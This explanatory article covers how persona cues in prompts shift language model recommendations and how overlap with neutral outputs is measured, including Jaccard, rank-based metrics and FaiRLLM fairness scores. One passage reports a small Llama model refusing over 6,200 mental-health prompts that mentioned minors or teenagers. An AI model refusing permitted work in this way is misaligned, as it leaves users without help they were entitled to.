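# Persona and personality cues in prompts: how they change language model outputs, and what overlap with neutral outputs measures

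## How a description of a person in the prompt changes what a model produces

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to a language model such as ChatGPT. A persona cue is any part of the prompt that indicates what kind of person is involved. Users include these cues when they describe themselves, and researchers add them to find out how much the answer changes. Researchers often study recommendations of films, songs or universities, because two lists are much easier to compare than two essays.

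*PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) compares film recommendations requested with and without a personality description. The prompt "Recommend 15 popular movies suitable for a general audience" returned titles including *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Godfather*, *The Dark Knight*, *Forrest Gump*, *Inception* and *Pulp Fiction*. A request for 15 films for a young woman described as "very agreeable, introverted, and emotionally sensitive" returned titles including *The Notebook*, *Twilight*, *The Vow*, *A Walk to Remember*, *Dear John* and *Safe Haven*. The paper prints these six titles from each list, and none appears in both sets. Full lists of 15 did overlap. ChatGPT's film lists with and without a personality description had a Jaccard index (shared titles divided by all the different titles in both lists) of 0.25, which means six shared titles for two lists of 15. DeepSeek's index was 0.18.

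Besides describing personality, the second request gives the user's sex and age, and it drops the words "popular" and "suitable for a general audience", which on their own would make a list more likely to include films like *The Godfather*. The example is therefore good evidence that a description, together with the wording that accompanies it, can change most of a list, but poor evidence that introversion caused the change.

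### From the description to the list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the arithmetic. The model first turns everything in its context into a vector of numbers, *h*. The context covers the prompt, any earlier conversation and any material that the system has retrieved or remembered. For each token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, the model also holds a second vector, *w*, and a constant, *b*. The score of a candidate token is then

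score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training fixes *w* and *b*, and only *h* depends on the prompt, so the same token can score high after one request and low after another.

The word "introverted" gets into *h* through attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in the text. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy calculation with the three-word prompt "refund order please", the last position draws about 31 percent of its information from the first word, 44 percent from the second and 25 percent from the third. A real model repeats this over many layers, and the arithmetic doesn't separate the request from the description of the person making it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) argue that incidental details and choices of wording, including ones the user never meant as information, can therefore bring up patterns that bias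 a model's recommendations.

Those patterns come from training, which adjusts the model's numbers so that tokens likely to follow a given kind of text score high after it. If people who write about sensitive, introverted young women also tend to write about *The Notebook*, the description will raise that title's score. This is how such associations generally form, but Sah's lists do not show where this particular one came from.

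A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become probabilities of 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. If a description adds 1.0 to the second score, that token's probability doubles to 0.41, while the first token's drops to 0.47 but remains the highest. A program that always takes the most probable token would therefore produce the same text as before. If the description added 1.2 instead, the second token would overtake the first and the text would change. A visible change is thus a rather coarse sign of how far a description has moved the probabilities, because a large shift can leave the text the same and a small one can change it when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

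After the program chooses a token, it adds that token to the context and repeats the whole calculation. Once *The Notebook* is first in a list, the model scores candidates for second place with that title in the context, which would probably favour other romances even if the description had no further influence. One early change may therefore account for several later ones, so the fifteen titles are not independent reactions to the word "introverted".

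### Why the same prompt can give two different outputs

Most chat programs do not always take the most probable token. They sample, which means that they draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so that a candidate with a probability of 0.20 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature controls how even the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature *T* before applying softmax:

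probability of token *i* = exp(score *i* / *T*) / sum of exp(score *j* / *T*) over all tokens *j*

With the four scores above, the leading candidate has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.45 at 2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the top token every time instead. This is called greedy decoding, and researchers who want repeatable results often choose it because it involves no random draw.

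In practice it does not guarantee them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size varies with how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines found that this is the main cause, and not, as is commonly thought, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a graphics processor, gave identical results every time.

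The resulting differences are typically in the last digits of a score. They matter when two candidates are nearly tied, because a last-digit difference can then reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. When the temperature is above zero, this numerical noise also changes the probability of drawing each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A request for film recommendations has many acceptable answers, so near-ties are presumably common at the start of each title, more so than in the answer to a question with one right answer.

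Two requests can also differ even when their prompts look the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the provider may have changed the model version between requests, or that the system may have put different remembered or retrieved material into the context. A fixed random seed makes the sampling draw repeatable but does not remove these differences. Before researchers can attribute a changed title to a description, they need to know the rerun overlap, which is how much two outputs from exactly the same prompt have in common.

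### Kinds of persona cue

The most direct cue is a user description, in which the person asking says something about themselves. One of Sah's prompts begins "I am an introverted movie lover who prefers thoughtful, emotional stories," which gives both a personality trait and a taste in films. If the model recommends thoughtful, emotional films, the stated taste is enough to explain them, and the mention of introversion may have had no effect. This problem recurs with prompts of this kind.

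Many of the personality descriptions in this research draw on the Big Five. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), following the psychologists McCrae and John, describes the Big Five as a model of stable patterns in behaviour, thought and feeling along five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An introvert is low in extraversion, and "emotionally sensitive" is a loose everyday term for high neuroticism.

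An assigned persona describes the model rather than the user. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025) define it as a role that describes how the user expects the model to behave. They assigned seven models 162 such roles, from "a teacher" to "a woman". Researchers can assign personalities in the same way. One instruction in *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) begins "You are a person with very high Agreeableness" and then prescribes empathy, supportive suggestions and gentle, cooperative language. The default condition is an empty instruction.

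A prompt can describe the user ("I am agreeable") or assign the model a persona ("You are agreeable"). The two are easy to confuse because the wording is so similar. A description of the user gives the model information that may or may not call for a different answer, whereas an assigned persona instructs it to answer differently. A model that ignored the persona and produced its usual output would have failed to follow the instruction, so low overlap with that output is hardly a fault when a persona is assigned.

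A prompt can also contain implicit cues, which reveal something about a person without stating it. Kantharuban and colleagues give the example of a high school student who asks which universities to consider. When the question gave no sign of the student's identity, the model recommended prestigious institutions that historically admitted mostly white students. When the student stated that they were Black, it recommended historically Black colleges and universities. In a third version, the student mentioned only volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The recommendations again matched the student's inferred race, although the student had not hinted at wanting that. Dialect and names can also act as implicit cues.

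Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six explicit and implicit cues in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. For four of the cues, they gave the model either a name or an explicit statement, such as "I am" followed by a gender, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the background instructions that a developer writes). The other two cues were earlier conversations, one set from real people and one generated by language models. They took the names from North Carolina voter registration data and kept those for which at least 90 percent of bearers had the attribute in question, so a name will suggest the wrong attribute for some users.

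Weeber and colleagues regard real conversation history as the most realistic of the six cues, because every message after the first in a chat comes with some history, whereas people rarely announce their race or gender before asking a question. Chat programs with memory also carry over details from earlier sessions, so a user may send the model a persona cue without typing one in the request. The findings also depend on which cue is used, so a result for explicit statements may not hold for names.

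### The basic comparison

To measure what a cue does, researchers need something to compare with. The neutral prompt is the same request without the persona cue, and the neutral output is what the model produces for it. Sah, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairEval*, lay out the comparison in three steps:

1. Send the neutral prompt and keep the resulting list of the first *K* items, *R*.
2. Add a cue *a* to that prompt, send it again and keep the new list, *Rᵃ*.
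3. Compute the similarity of *R* and *Rᵃ*.

They repeat this for many prompts and average the results, which gives one figure per cue:

Sim(*a*) = (1/*M*) × sum of Sim(*Rₘ*, *Rₘᵃ*) over prompts *m* = 1 to *M*

The neutral template is "I am a fan of", followed by the name of a director or musician and a request for a list of titles. The version with a cue adds a few words before "fan", such as a race and an occupation. The prompts covered 1,000 directors and 1,000 musicians and requested lists of 25 from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both of which newer models have since replaced. This design is better controlled than a contrast between "a general audience" and a sensitive young woman, because the stated taste stays the same while the description changes.

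In one example from Sah and colleagues, a user with no stated identity who asked for science fiction films got *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*, while a Middle Eastern female professor got *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*. Neither of the professor's films is science fiction, so the description seems to have displaced the request. They conclude that the model put cultural or occupational stereotypes ahead of what the user wanted. *The Notebook*, by contrast, is at least a possible answer to the request that produced it.

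The comparison depends on the two prompts differing only in the cue, and researchers do not always manage this. In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026), Sah, Lian and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, at temperature zero, for 25 songs for a Selena Gomez fan. The titles they show for the neutral prompt are all Gomez's own. For a Black female fan, and for an African American female doctor, the lists also included songs by other singers, such as "Drivers License" and "Levitating". However, both of those prompts also asked for songs "based on my personality", though neither described a personality. The neutral prompt did not include this phrase, which may have broadened the request by itself.

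Researchers interpret a changed output in four main ways. Some see it as unfair, because they think people with the same request and tastes should get the same recommendations whoever they are. FairEval therefore counts low similarity as a sign of possible bias. Others see inconsistency, particularly when one personality description changes the list a lot and another barely changes it. The change can also be personalisation, since a description is evidence of what someone would enjoy and a good recommender should use it. Or it may be ordinary variation that a second run of the neutral prompt would also have produced.

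## How the overlap between two lists is calculated

Researchers usually start from the Jaccard index, J(*A*, *B*), which is the number of items that sets *A* and *B* share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The botanist Paul Jaccard published it in 1901 in a study of plant distribution in the Alps and the Jura. Two lists of *K* titles that share *s* titles contain 2*K* − *s* distinct titles, so the index is *s* / (2*K* − *s*). For lists of 20 titles, the index is 18/22 = 0.82 with 18 shared titles, 15/25 = 0.60 with 15, and 10/30 = 0.33 with 10.

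It is easy to read 0.33 as meaning that only a third of the list survived, when in fact half of it did. Each replacement lowers the index twice, because the lost title leaves the top of the fraction and the new one adds to the bottom. For lists of equal length, the fraction of each list that also appears in the other is

shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

which turns 0.33 back into 0.50.

In *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the 20 titles ChatGPT listed for a fan with no stated identity with the 20 it listed when the prompt stated the fan's race, religion, age or another trait. The average overlap index ranged from 0.33 to 0.57 for films and from 0.65 to 0.80 for music, depending on the group. This means the two lists shared roughly 10 to 15 films or 16 to 18 songs out of 20.

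The conversion can also reveal mistakes. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI assistant's brand recommendations change when a buyer rewords a question, such as from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customer relationships). Their average index for such rewordings was 0.288, which converts to a change of about 55 percent of each list, the same figure they report. For two runs of the same prompt, they report an index of 0.50 to 0.61 and a change of 33 to 38 percent, but the formula converts that index to a change of 24 to 33 percent.

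Converting an average index is less exact than converting the index of a single pair, because it gives only an upper limit on the average share of titles in common. If one pair of lists is identical and another has nothing in common, the average index is 0.5, which the formula converts to 0.67, although the lists share only half their titles on average. Differences between index values are also hard to interpret, because the effect of losing one shared title depends on how many the lists shared before. For lists of 20, it lowers the index by 0.10 if the lists were identical, 0.05 if they shared 11 titles and 0.03 if they shared only one. The same problem affects SNSR and SNSV, which measure how widely these averages spread across groups, and PAFS, a similar measure for personality descriptions.

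### Overlap by chance

Two lists picked at random would still overlap somewhat. If each list has *K* titles drawn from a catalogue of *N*, each title in one list has a probability of *K*/*N* of also being in the other, so the lists share *K*²/*N* titles on average. For lists of 20, that is 0.4 titles from a catalogue of 1,000 (an index of about 0.01), 4 titles from a catalogue of 100 (about 0.11) and 10 titles from a catalogue of 40 (about 0.33). An index of 0.33 is therefore far above chance for a catalogue of 1,000 but about what chance would produce for a catalogue of 40.

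The relevant catalogue contains only the titles that could plausibly answer the request. If a director made 25 films and the model lists only those, two lists of 20 must share at least 15 films, so the index cannot fall below 0.60, whatever details about the user the prompt includes.

Chance overlap rises further when some titles are more popular than others. For two independent lists, the expected number of shared titles is the sum of the squares of each title's probability of appearing, which is smallest when all titles are equally likely. Suppose ten hits in a catalogue of 1,000 each have a 90 percent chance of appearing, and the other titles are equally likely to fill the remaining 11 places. The two lists would then share about 8.2 titles instead of 0.4, for an index of about 0.26.

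At the other extreme, *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a pilot that sent 150 questions from simulated buyers of financial technology to a commercial AI system. The answers named about five brands each and 530 different brands in all. By the formula, two answers would share about 0.05 brands by chance (5²/530), which gives an index of about 0.005. The measured average for answers to two questions from the same simulated buyer was 0.010. When recommendations vary this widely, chance produces almost no overlap, so even a modest overlap needs another explanation.

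A chance-corrected index subtracts the expected overlap and rescales what is left, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical lists:

corrected overlap = (*s* − *K*²/*N*) / (*K* − *K*²/*N*)

Two lists of 20 titles that share ten score 0.49 with a catalogue of 1,000, 0.38 with one of 100 and 0 with one of 40. But the catalogue size, *N*, is unknown when a model can name any film in existence. Jack and colleagues had the same problem when they checked whether two models extracted the same brand names from an answer. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance by using the number of items that both sides left out, but the brand data contained only brands that at least one model had found. Researchers can instead estimate chance overlap by comparing lists that answer unrelated requests.

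### Two groups and one neutral list

Studies of persona cues usually compare each group's list with the neutral list. Two groups with the same score may have received lists with no titles in common. For example, if the neutral list contains titles 1 to 20, one group's list might keep titles 1 to 10 and add ten new ones, while the other group's keeps titles 11 to 20 and adds ten different new ones. Each list has an index of 0.33 with the neutral list and 0 with the other group's list. If both groups had instead received the first of these lists, each would still have an index of 0.33 with the neutral list, but their index with each other would be 1.

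High scores do impose a limit. The Jaccard distance, 1 − J, obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from *a* to *b* is never more than the distance from *a* to *n* plus the distance from *n* to *b*. With *n* as the neutral list and *a* and *b* as the two groups' lists, rearranging gives

J(*a*, *b*) ≥ J(*a*, *n*) + J(*b*, *n*) − 1

*A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (2016) gives two short proofs of the inequality and mentions several older ones, including one based on random orderings. If all the titles are shuffled, the probability that two lists have the same first title in the shuffled order equals their Jaccard index. If *a* and *b* have different first titles, at least one of them must also differ from *n*. The probability that *a* and *b* differ is therefore at most the probability that *a* and *n* differ plus the probability that *b* and *n* differ. *On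 the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026) restates a result by Kosub that the inequality also holds when some titles count for more than others.

With 0.33 for each group, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality sets no useful minimum. With 0.82 for each, the two groups' lists must have an index of at least 0.64. The inequality also implies that J(*a*, *b*) is at most 1 minus the difference between the groups' scores. If the scores are unequal, the groups' lists must therefore differ, but they can also differ when the scores are equal.

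Both limits hold for averages over many prompts, so they apply to published results. In Zhang and colleagues' film data, the groups for body type had almost the same average overlap with the neutral lists, between 0.533 and 0.540. For the groups at the two ends of that range, the inequality guarantees only that their average index with each other is at least 0.07. Counting titles gives a somewhat better limit if every prompt produced about the average overlap. Each list would share 14 titles with the neutral list, so the two would share at least eight with each other. Their index could then be anywhere from 0.25 to nearly 1.

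Comparing the groups' lists directly shows how much they overlap with each other and requires no further calls to the model. CVS Health's *Recommendation Metrics*, the documentation for a software package called LangFair, compares example song lists for men and women with neutral lists and with each other. The average index is 0.67 between the men's and neutral lists, 0.82 between the women's and neutral lists, and 0.54 between the men's and women's lists.

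### Measures that take order into account

The Jaccard index treats each list as a set, so moving a film from first place to twentieth does not change the score. This is a drawback if people look mainly at the top few recommendations. Three other measures use the order, each in a different way.

SERP\*, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a score for misinformation in search results, gives each shared title points based on its place in the list produced with the cue. First place earns *K* points, and each place below it earns one fewer, down to one point for last place. The score is the sum of these points divided by the largest possible sum, *K*(*K* + 1)/2.

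PRAG\*, also from Zhang and colleagues, is calculated from every pair of titles in the list produced with the cue. A pair counts if the title ranked higher in this list is also in the neutral list and ranks above the other title there. A title missing from the neutral list is treated as ranking below all the titles in it. The score is the number of pairs that count divided by the total number of pairs, *K*(*K* − 1)/2.

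Rank-biased overlap compares the first title in each list, then the top two, the top three and so on. It calculates the fraction of titles that the lists share at each depth, then averages these fractions with weights 1, *p*, *p*², and so on. A smaller *p* gives more weight to the top of the lists. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (Motger, Franch and colleagues, 2026) used *p* = 0.9 for lists of 20 apps and found that changing it to 0.8 or 1.0 made little difference to how the models compared in consistency.

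The example below compares a neutral list of four titles, A, B, C and D, with three lists that each replace D with a new title, X. Rank-biased overlap is calculated with *p* = 0.9 and divided by the sum of the weights so that identical lists score 1.

| List with the cue | Jaccard | SERP\* | PRAG\* | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| C, B, A, X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
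| X, A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Reversing A, B and C leaves SERP\* at 0.90, because the same three places still hold shared titles. The reversal halves PRAG\*, but a PRAG\* score doesn't show how many titles changed. The list A, B, C, X gets a perfect PRAG\* score although X is new. In lists of 20, replacing the bottom ten titles and leaving the top ten as they were gives a PRAG\* of 0.76 and a Jaccard index of 0.33.

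SERP\* also depends on which list supplies the ranks. The list X, A, B, C scores 0.60 with its own ranks and 0.90 with the neutral list's ranks. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) removes this asymmetry by calculating SERP and PRAG in both directions and keeping the smaller value.

Published scores do not always match the formulas printed with them. If two lists of 20 share 18 titles, the SERP\* formula that Zhang and colleagues print gives at least 0.81, even with the shared titles in the lowest places. Yet their highest reported SERP\* is 0.25, for music lists with an average Jaccard index of 0.80. CVS Health's example has the same problem, with a maximum SERP of 0.29 and a maximum Jaccard index of 0.82. The software may have divided by 2*K*(*K* + 1) instead of *K*(*K* + 1)/2, an easy coding mistake that would produce values of this size, but this is only a guess. Sah and colleagues print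 PRAG\* with a denominator of *K*(*K* + 1) instead of *K*(*K* − 1)/2, which would give two identical lists of 25 a score of only 0.46. Comparisons within one study may still be valid despite these differences in scale, but comparisons between studies or between measures may not be. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists the choice of similarity measure as one of the things that can change a study's results.

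### List lengths, refusals and titles

A model asked for 20 titles sometimes returns only 15. Even if all 15 are in the neutral list, the index is 15/20 = 0.75, about the same as if three titles in a full list of 20 had been replaced. The overlap coefficient instead divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list, which gives 15/15 = 1. But it can overstate the similarity when a list is very short, since a list containing only one very famous film would also score 1 if that film were in the neutral list.

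Reporting both measures shows whether list length is responsible for a result. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports both for three models that picked genes from a table of statistical results. The models ranked in the same order on both measures, so unequal set sizes did not explain the differences between them. Researchers can also prevent unequal lengths from the start. Motger and colleagues required answers in a fixed data format and excluded Perplexity's Sonar model partly because its lists varied in length.

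A refusal produces an empty list, which has an index of 0 with any neutral list, the same as a list of 20 entirely different films. Riasat notes that a zero can come from either. If a model refuses one prompt in ten and otherwise reaches 0.80, its average drops to 0.72. Leaving refusals out is not always right, because they may depend on the user. In *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, a small Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts from a mental-health dataset when words such as "minor" or "teenager" appeared. The blank answers counted as low fairness scores. A separate refusal rate for each group would show whether refusals differ between groups without letting them lower the average overlap.

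Before any of these calculations, someone must decide when two titles count as the same. Zhang and colleagues found much lower similarity for films when they wrote their prompts in Chinese, because ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English titles at random. If two lists contain the same 20 films but five have Chinese titles in one list and English titles in the other, a program that compares text finds 15 matches and gives an index of 0.60. Small differences in how a title is written have the same effect. One song in CVS Health's example appears as "I Don't Care (with Justin Bieber)", which would not match "I Don't Care".

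Looser matching causes the opposite error, treating different items as the same. A rule that ignores everything after the main title would merge *The Godfather* with *The Godfather Part II*, and even exact matching treats the 1994 and 2019 versions of *The Lion King* as one film. For brand names, Jack and colleagues converted everything to lower case, removed punctuation and dropped names shorter than three characters, except known brands such as EY and BP. They also excluded words like "Up" and "Pro", which are rarely brand names. That exclusion would remove Pixar's *Up* from a list of films, so a matching rule that works for one subject may not work for another.

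Extracting recommendations from ordinary prose adds another source of error. Jack and colleagues had two models read each answer and kept only the brands that both classed as recommended. The two models' lists for the same answer had an average index of 0.65 to 0.67. In *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, two extraction models agreed exactly on 36 percent of answers, with an average index of 0.74. Some of the apparent change between two answers may therefore come from the extraction.

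### Single runs and pooled runs

Because outputs vary from run to run, researchers often send the same prompt several times. They can then compare runs in pairs and average the overlaps, or pool each prompt's items into one set and compare the sets. The two methods can give very different values.

Pooling lists from several runs can raise or lower the index, depending on whether the varying titles come from a small stock or an almost unlimited one. Suppose every list of 20 contains the same ten titles, plus ten drawn at random from a stock of 20 others. Two single lists share 15 titles on average, for an index of about 0.60. After five runs, almost every title in the stock has appeared, so two sets pooled from five runs each have an index of about 0.96. Now suppose the ten varying titles are new every time. Two single lists have an index of 10/30 = 0.33. Two sets pooled from five runs each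 contain the 10 constant titles and 50 others, so their index is 10/110 = 0.09. With ten runs each, it falls to 10/210 = 0.05.

Real models produce lists that partly overlap. Motger and colleagues asked ten models for 20 apps, ten times each. A model that gave the same apps every time would have named 20 different apps in total, and one that never repeated an app would have named 200. The most consistent model named 36 on average, and the least consistent named 94.

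The pools used to measure overlap between descriptions should therefore contain as many runs as those used to measure overlap within one description. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) ran each question ten times for each of ten buyer descriptions, such as a London business owner. To compare two descriptions, they pooled all ten runs for each. To see how much the answers varied under one description, they compared five of its runs with the other five. In the example with new titles every time, this procedure would give an overlap of 0.05 between descriptions and 0.09 within one, which would look like an effect of the description even if there were none. In the example with a small stock of titles, the larger pools would raise the overlap between descriptions and could hide a real effect.

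They also compared both figures with the 0.50 to 0.61 from their earlier study of rewordings, which came from pairs of single runs. Their overlap within a description was lower, at 0.42 to 0.51, and they attributed this to using ten runs instead of 30. But more runs make an average over single pairs steadier, not systematically higher, so the pooling or the different prompts are more likely explanations.

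*Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* acknowledges a similar mismatch in the pilot with simulated buyers. The average index was 0.010 between single answers to two questions from the same buyer, and 0.020 between pools of five answers from two different buyers. A pool of five answers holds about 25 brands, and two random sets of 25 from 530 would have an index of about 0.02 by chance alone, so the higher figure doesn't show that different buyers got more similar brands than one buyer did.

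Comparing single runs in pairs avoids the difficulty and uses the same data. Ten runs for each of two descriptions give 45 pairs within each description and 100 pairs between the two descriptions.

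## The view that a list changed by a user's identity shows unfair treatment

Suppose two people tell ChatGPT that they are fans of the same film director and ask for 20 titles. One calls herself an African fan, the other an American fan. Both stated the same taste, so on this view they should get the same films. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, say that a recommender should give similar recommendations to people who are comparable in everything it knows about them except a sensitive attribute. Sensitive attributes are characteristics such as race, gender, age and religion, which anti-discrimination laws often protect.

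The principle is easiest to accept for recommendations that affect people's prospects. Rotar and colleagues mention a job recommender that steers women away from science and engineering because of biases in past data. A woman who never sees a vacancy cannot apply for it, and she cannot tell that the system showed it to a man with the same work history. Less is at stake in a list of films. *HALF* weights its fairness tests by the harm a biased answer could do, and it puts recommendation in the middle of three tiers because the damage builds up slowly and users can usually look elsewhere.

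### Changing the person or changing the word

The formal idea closest to this view is counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair towards an individual if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They had in mind automated decisions in lending, hiring, insurance and policing, and they tested the definition on predictions of law school success.

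Swapping "African" for "American" in a prompt changes only a word, whereas the definition involves changing the person's group. Someone who had grown up in another group might have gone to a different school, seen different films and ended up with a different favourite director. As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, anyone who applies the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Keeping the favourite director fixed in the prompt experiment is one such choice. It isolates the model's response to the word, but it can't show how the model would have treated the same person if they had lived a different life.

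A better match is counterfactual token fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposes for programs that classify text, such as filters for toxic comments. It requires the program to be robust to changes in the identity words. The paper allows for exceptions, which it calls asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, a harmless comment that mentions "black power" is more likely to become toxic if the phrase becomes "white power", so a good filter should change its answer. In recommendation, a Hindu user's request for wedding songs is probably a similar exception, but a request for more films by a user's favourite director probably isn't.

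Researchers have applied at least three different standards under the name of fairness. With *R* for the neutral list and *Rᵃ* and *Rᵇ* for the lists of any two groups, they are:

- **No change:** *Rᵃ* = *R*. Stating an identity leaves the list as it was.
- **No difference between groups:** *Rᵃ* = *Rᵇ*. Stating an identity may change the list, but it makes no difference which identity.
- **Equal similarity:** Sim(*Rᵃ*, *R*) = Sim(*Rᵇ*, *R*). The lists may differ from one another, provided that they are equally far from the neutral list.

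A model that meets the no-change standard also meets the other two, and a model that gives all groups the same list also gives them equal similarity. The reverse is not true in either case. Counterfactual token fairness corresponds to no difference between groups. *HALF* scores models by how close they come to no change. The benchmark that began this line of research uses equal similarity, the weakest of the three standards.

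### The FaiRLLM benchmark

That benchmark is FaiRLLM, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 in the study of ChatGPT's film and music lists. They used the 500 most popular singers in an MTV ranking and the 500 directors with the most popular films and television programmes on IMDb, because the model would probably know these names. The prompts used the same "I am a fan of" template as FairEval, and the words inserted before "fan" covered eight attributes: age, gender, race, religion, occupation, country, continent and body type. They ran ChatGPT at temperature zero.

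Zhang and colleagues do not treat a low average overlap with the neutral lists as unfair in itself. They look at how far the averages for the different groups are apart, using two measures:

SNSR = largest Sim(*a*) − smallest Sim(*a*)

SNSV = √( average over groups of (Sim(*a*) − mean Sim)² )

Sim(*a*) is the average similarity between group *a*'s lists and the neutral lists. SNSR stands for sensitive-to-neutral similarity range. The V in SNSV stands for variance, although the formula gives the standard deviation. Higher values of either measure count as less fair. For an attribute with only two groups, SNSV is half of SNSR, so it adds no information.

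These are some of the Jaccard results for films:

| Attribute | Lowest group | Highest group | SNSR | SNSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.380 | 0.573 | 0.193 | 0.060 |
| Race | 0.325 | 0.491 | 0.166 | 0.062 |
| Gender | 0.459 | 0.545 | 0.087 | 0.035 |
| Religion | 0.341 | 0.406 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Age | 0.512 | 0.541 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Body type | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

For race, the lowest and highest similarity scores correspond to roughly 10 and 13 films out of 20 shared with the neutral list. Zhang and colleagues call the group with the lowest similarity the most disadvantaged, and they note that these groups mostly match those that are disadvantaged in society. For continent, that group was African users. The pattern held when they shortened the lists and when they wrote the prompts in Chinese. It also held when they misspelled the continent, with the lists for an "Afrian"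 or "Africcan" fan further from the neutral lists than those for an "Amerian" one. The continent result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one prompt.

It is less clear why being far from the neutral list is a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues argue that some users prefer not to disclose their race or religion, and these users get the neutral list. If that list resembles what the model gives Americans, an African user who doesn't mention her identity gets a list better suited to someone else. But this harms her only if the list for "an African fan" would have suited her better, which would mean her identity was relevant to the request. Someone who thinks identity should make no difference would object to the African list, not the neutral one. The same gap in similarity thus supports two incompatible complaints, and the benchmark gives no way to choose between them.

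### What the range between groups gets right

Inserting almost any word into a prompt may change the list a little, which could look like bias if researchers considered only the overlap. SNSR removes this effect by comparing groups with one another. If every inserted word lowers the index by 0.2, all the group averages fall by 0.2 and the range between them stays the same, so researchers don't need to know how large the drop was. The effect cancels exactly only if every group's index falls by the same amount, which losing the same number of titles does not guarantee.

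There is some evidence of such a shared effect in an experiment by Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*. They trained a small Llama model to recommend ten films at a time from a catalogue of 3,883, gave it the viewing histories of 4,995 people, and added a description of age or gender. These are their averages before they tried to make the model fairer:

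| Description | Overlap with the neutral list | Overlap between the two groups' lists | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (under 35, or 35 and over) | 0.820 | 0.841 | 0.0017 |
| Gender (male or female) | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.0519 |

The lists for the two ages were more like each other than like the neutral list, as one would expect if part of the change came from mentioning age at all. The lists for men and women were less like each other than like the neutral list. Age looks slightly worse than gender when measured by overlap with the neutral list, but gender looks worse both in the direct comparison and by SNSR.

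### Where it goes wrong

SNSR is zero whenever every group's list changes by the same amount, including when every list changes completely. Rotar and colleagues found a case close to this. They gave three open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters) the histories of 300 news readers and 300 job seekers, and asked for five headlines or job titles suitable for "this user". Other prompts replaced "this user" with a pronoun or a role that suggests an age, such as "a senior citizen".

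For news and age, SNSR on the Jaccard index was at most 0.011 across all combinations of model and prompt, compared with 0.035 to 0.265 for news and gender. A lower SNSR is meant to indicate fairer treatment, but Rotar and colleagues say that the low scores for age do not mean the models were exceptionally fair. The age roles changed the headlines so much that every role's average overlap with the neutral lists was close to zero, so the averages could not differ much from one another.

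Some of that change was probably in the wording. The models wrote their own headlines instead of choosing from a catalogue, so two lists could cover the same stories without sharing an exact title. Rotar and colleagues therefore also used BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, and it gave higher similarities. The roles also change the request itself, since "suitable for a senior citizen" does not mean the same as "suitable for this user". The age roles for jobs produced the largest Jaccard range in the study, 0.571, but the principle does not require a college student and a working professional to get matching lists, because they differ in experience and in the hours they can work as well as in age.

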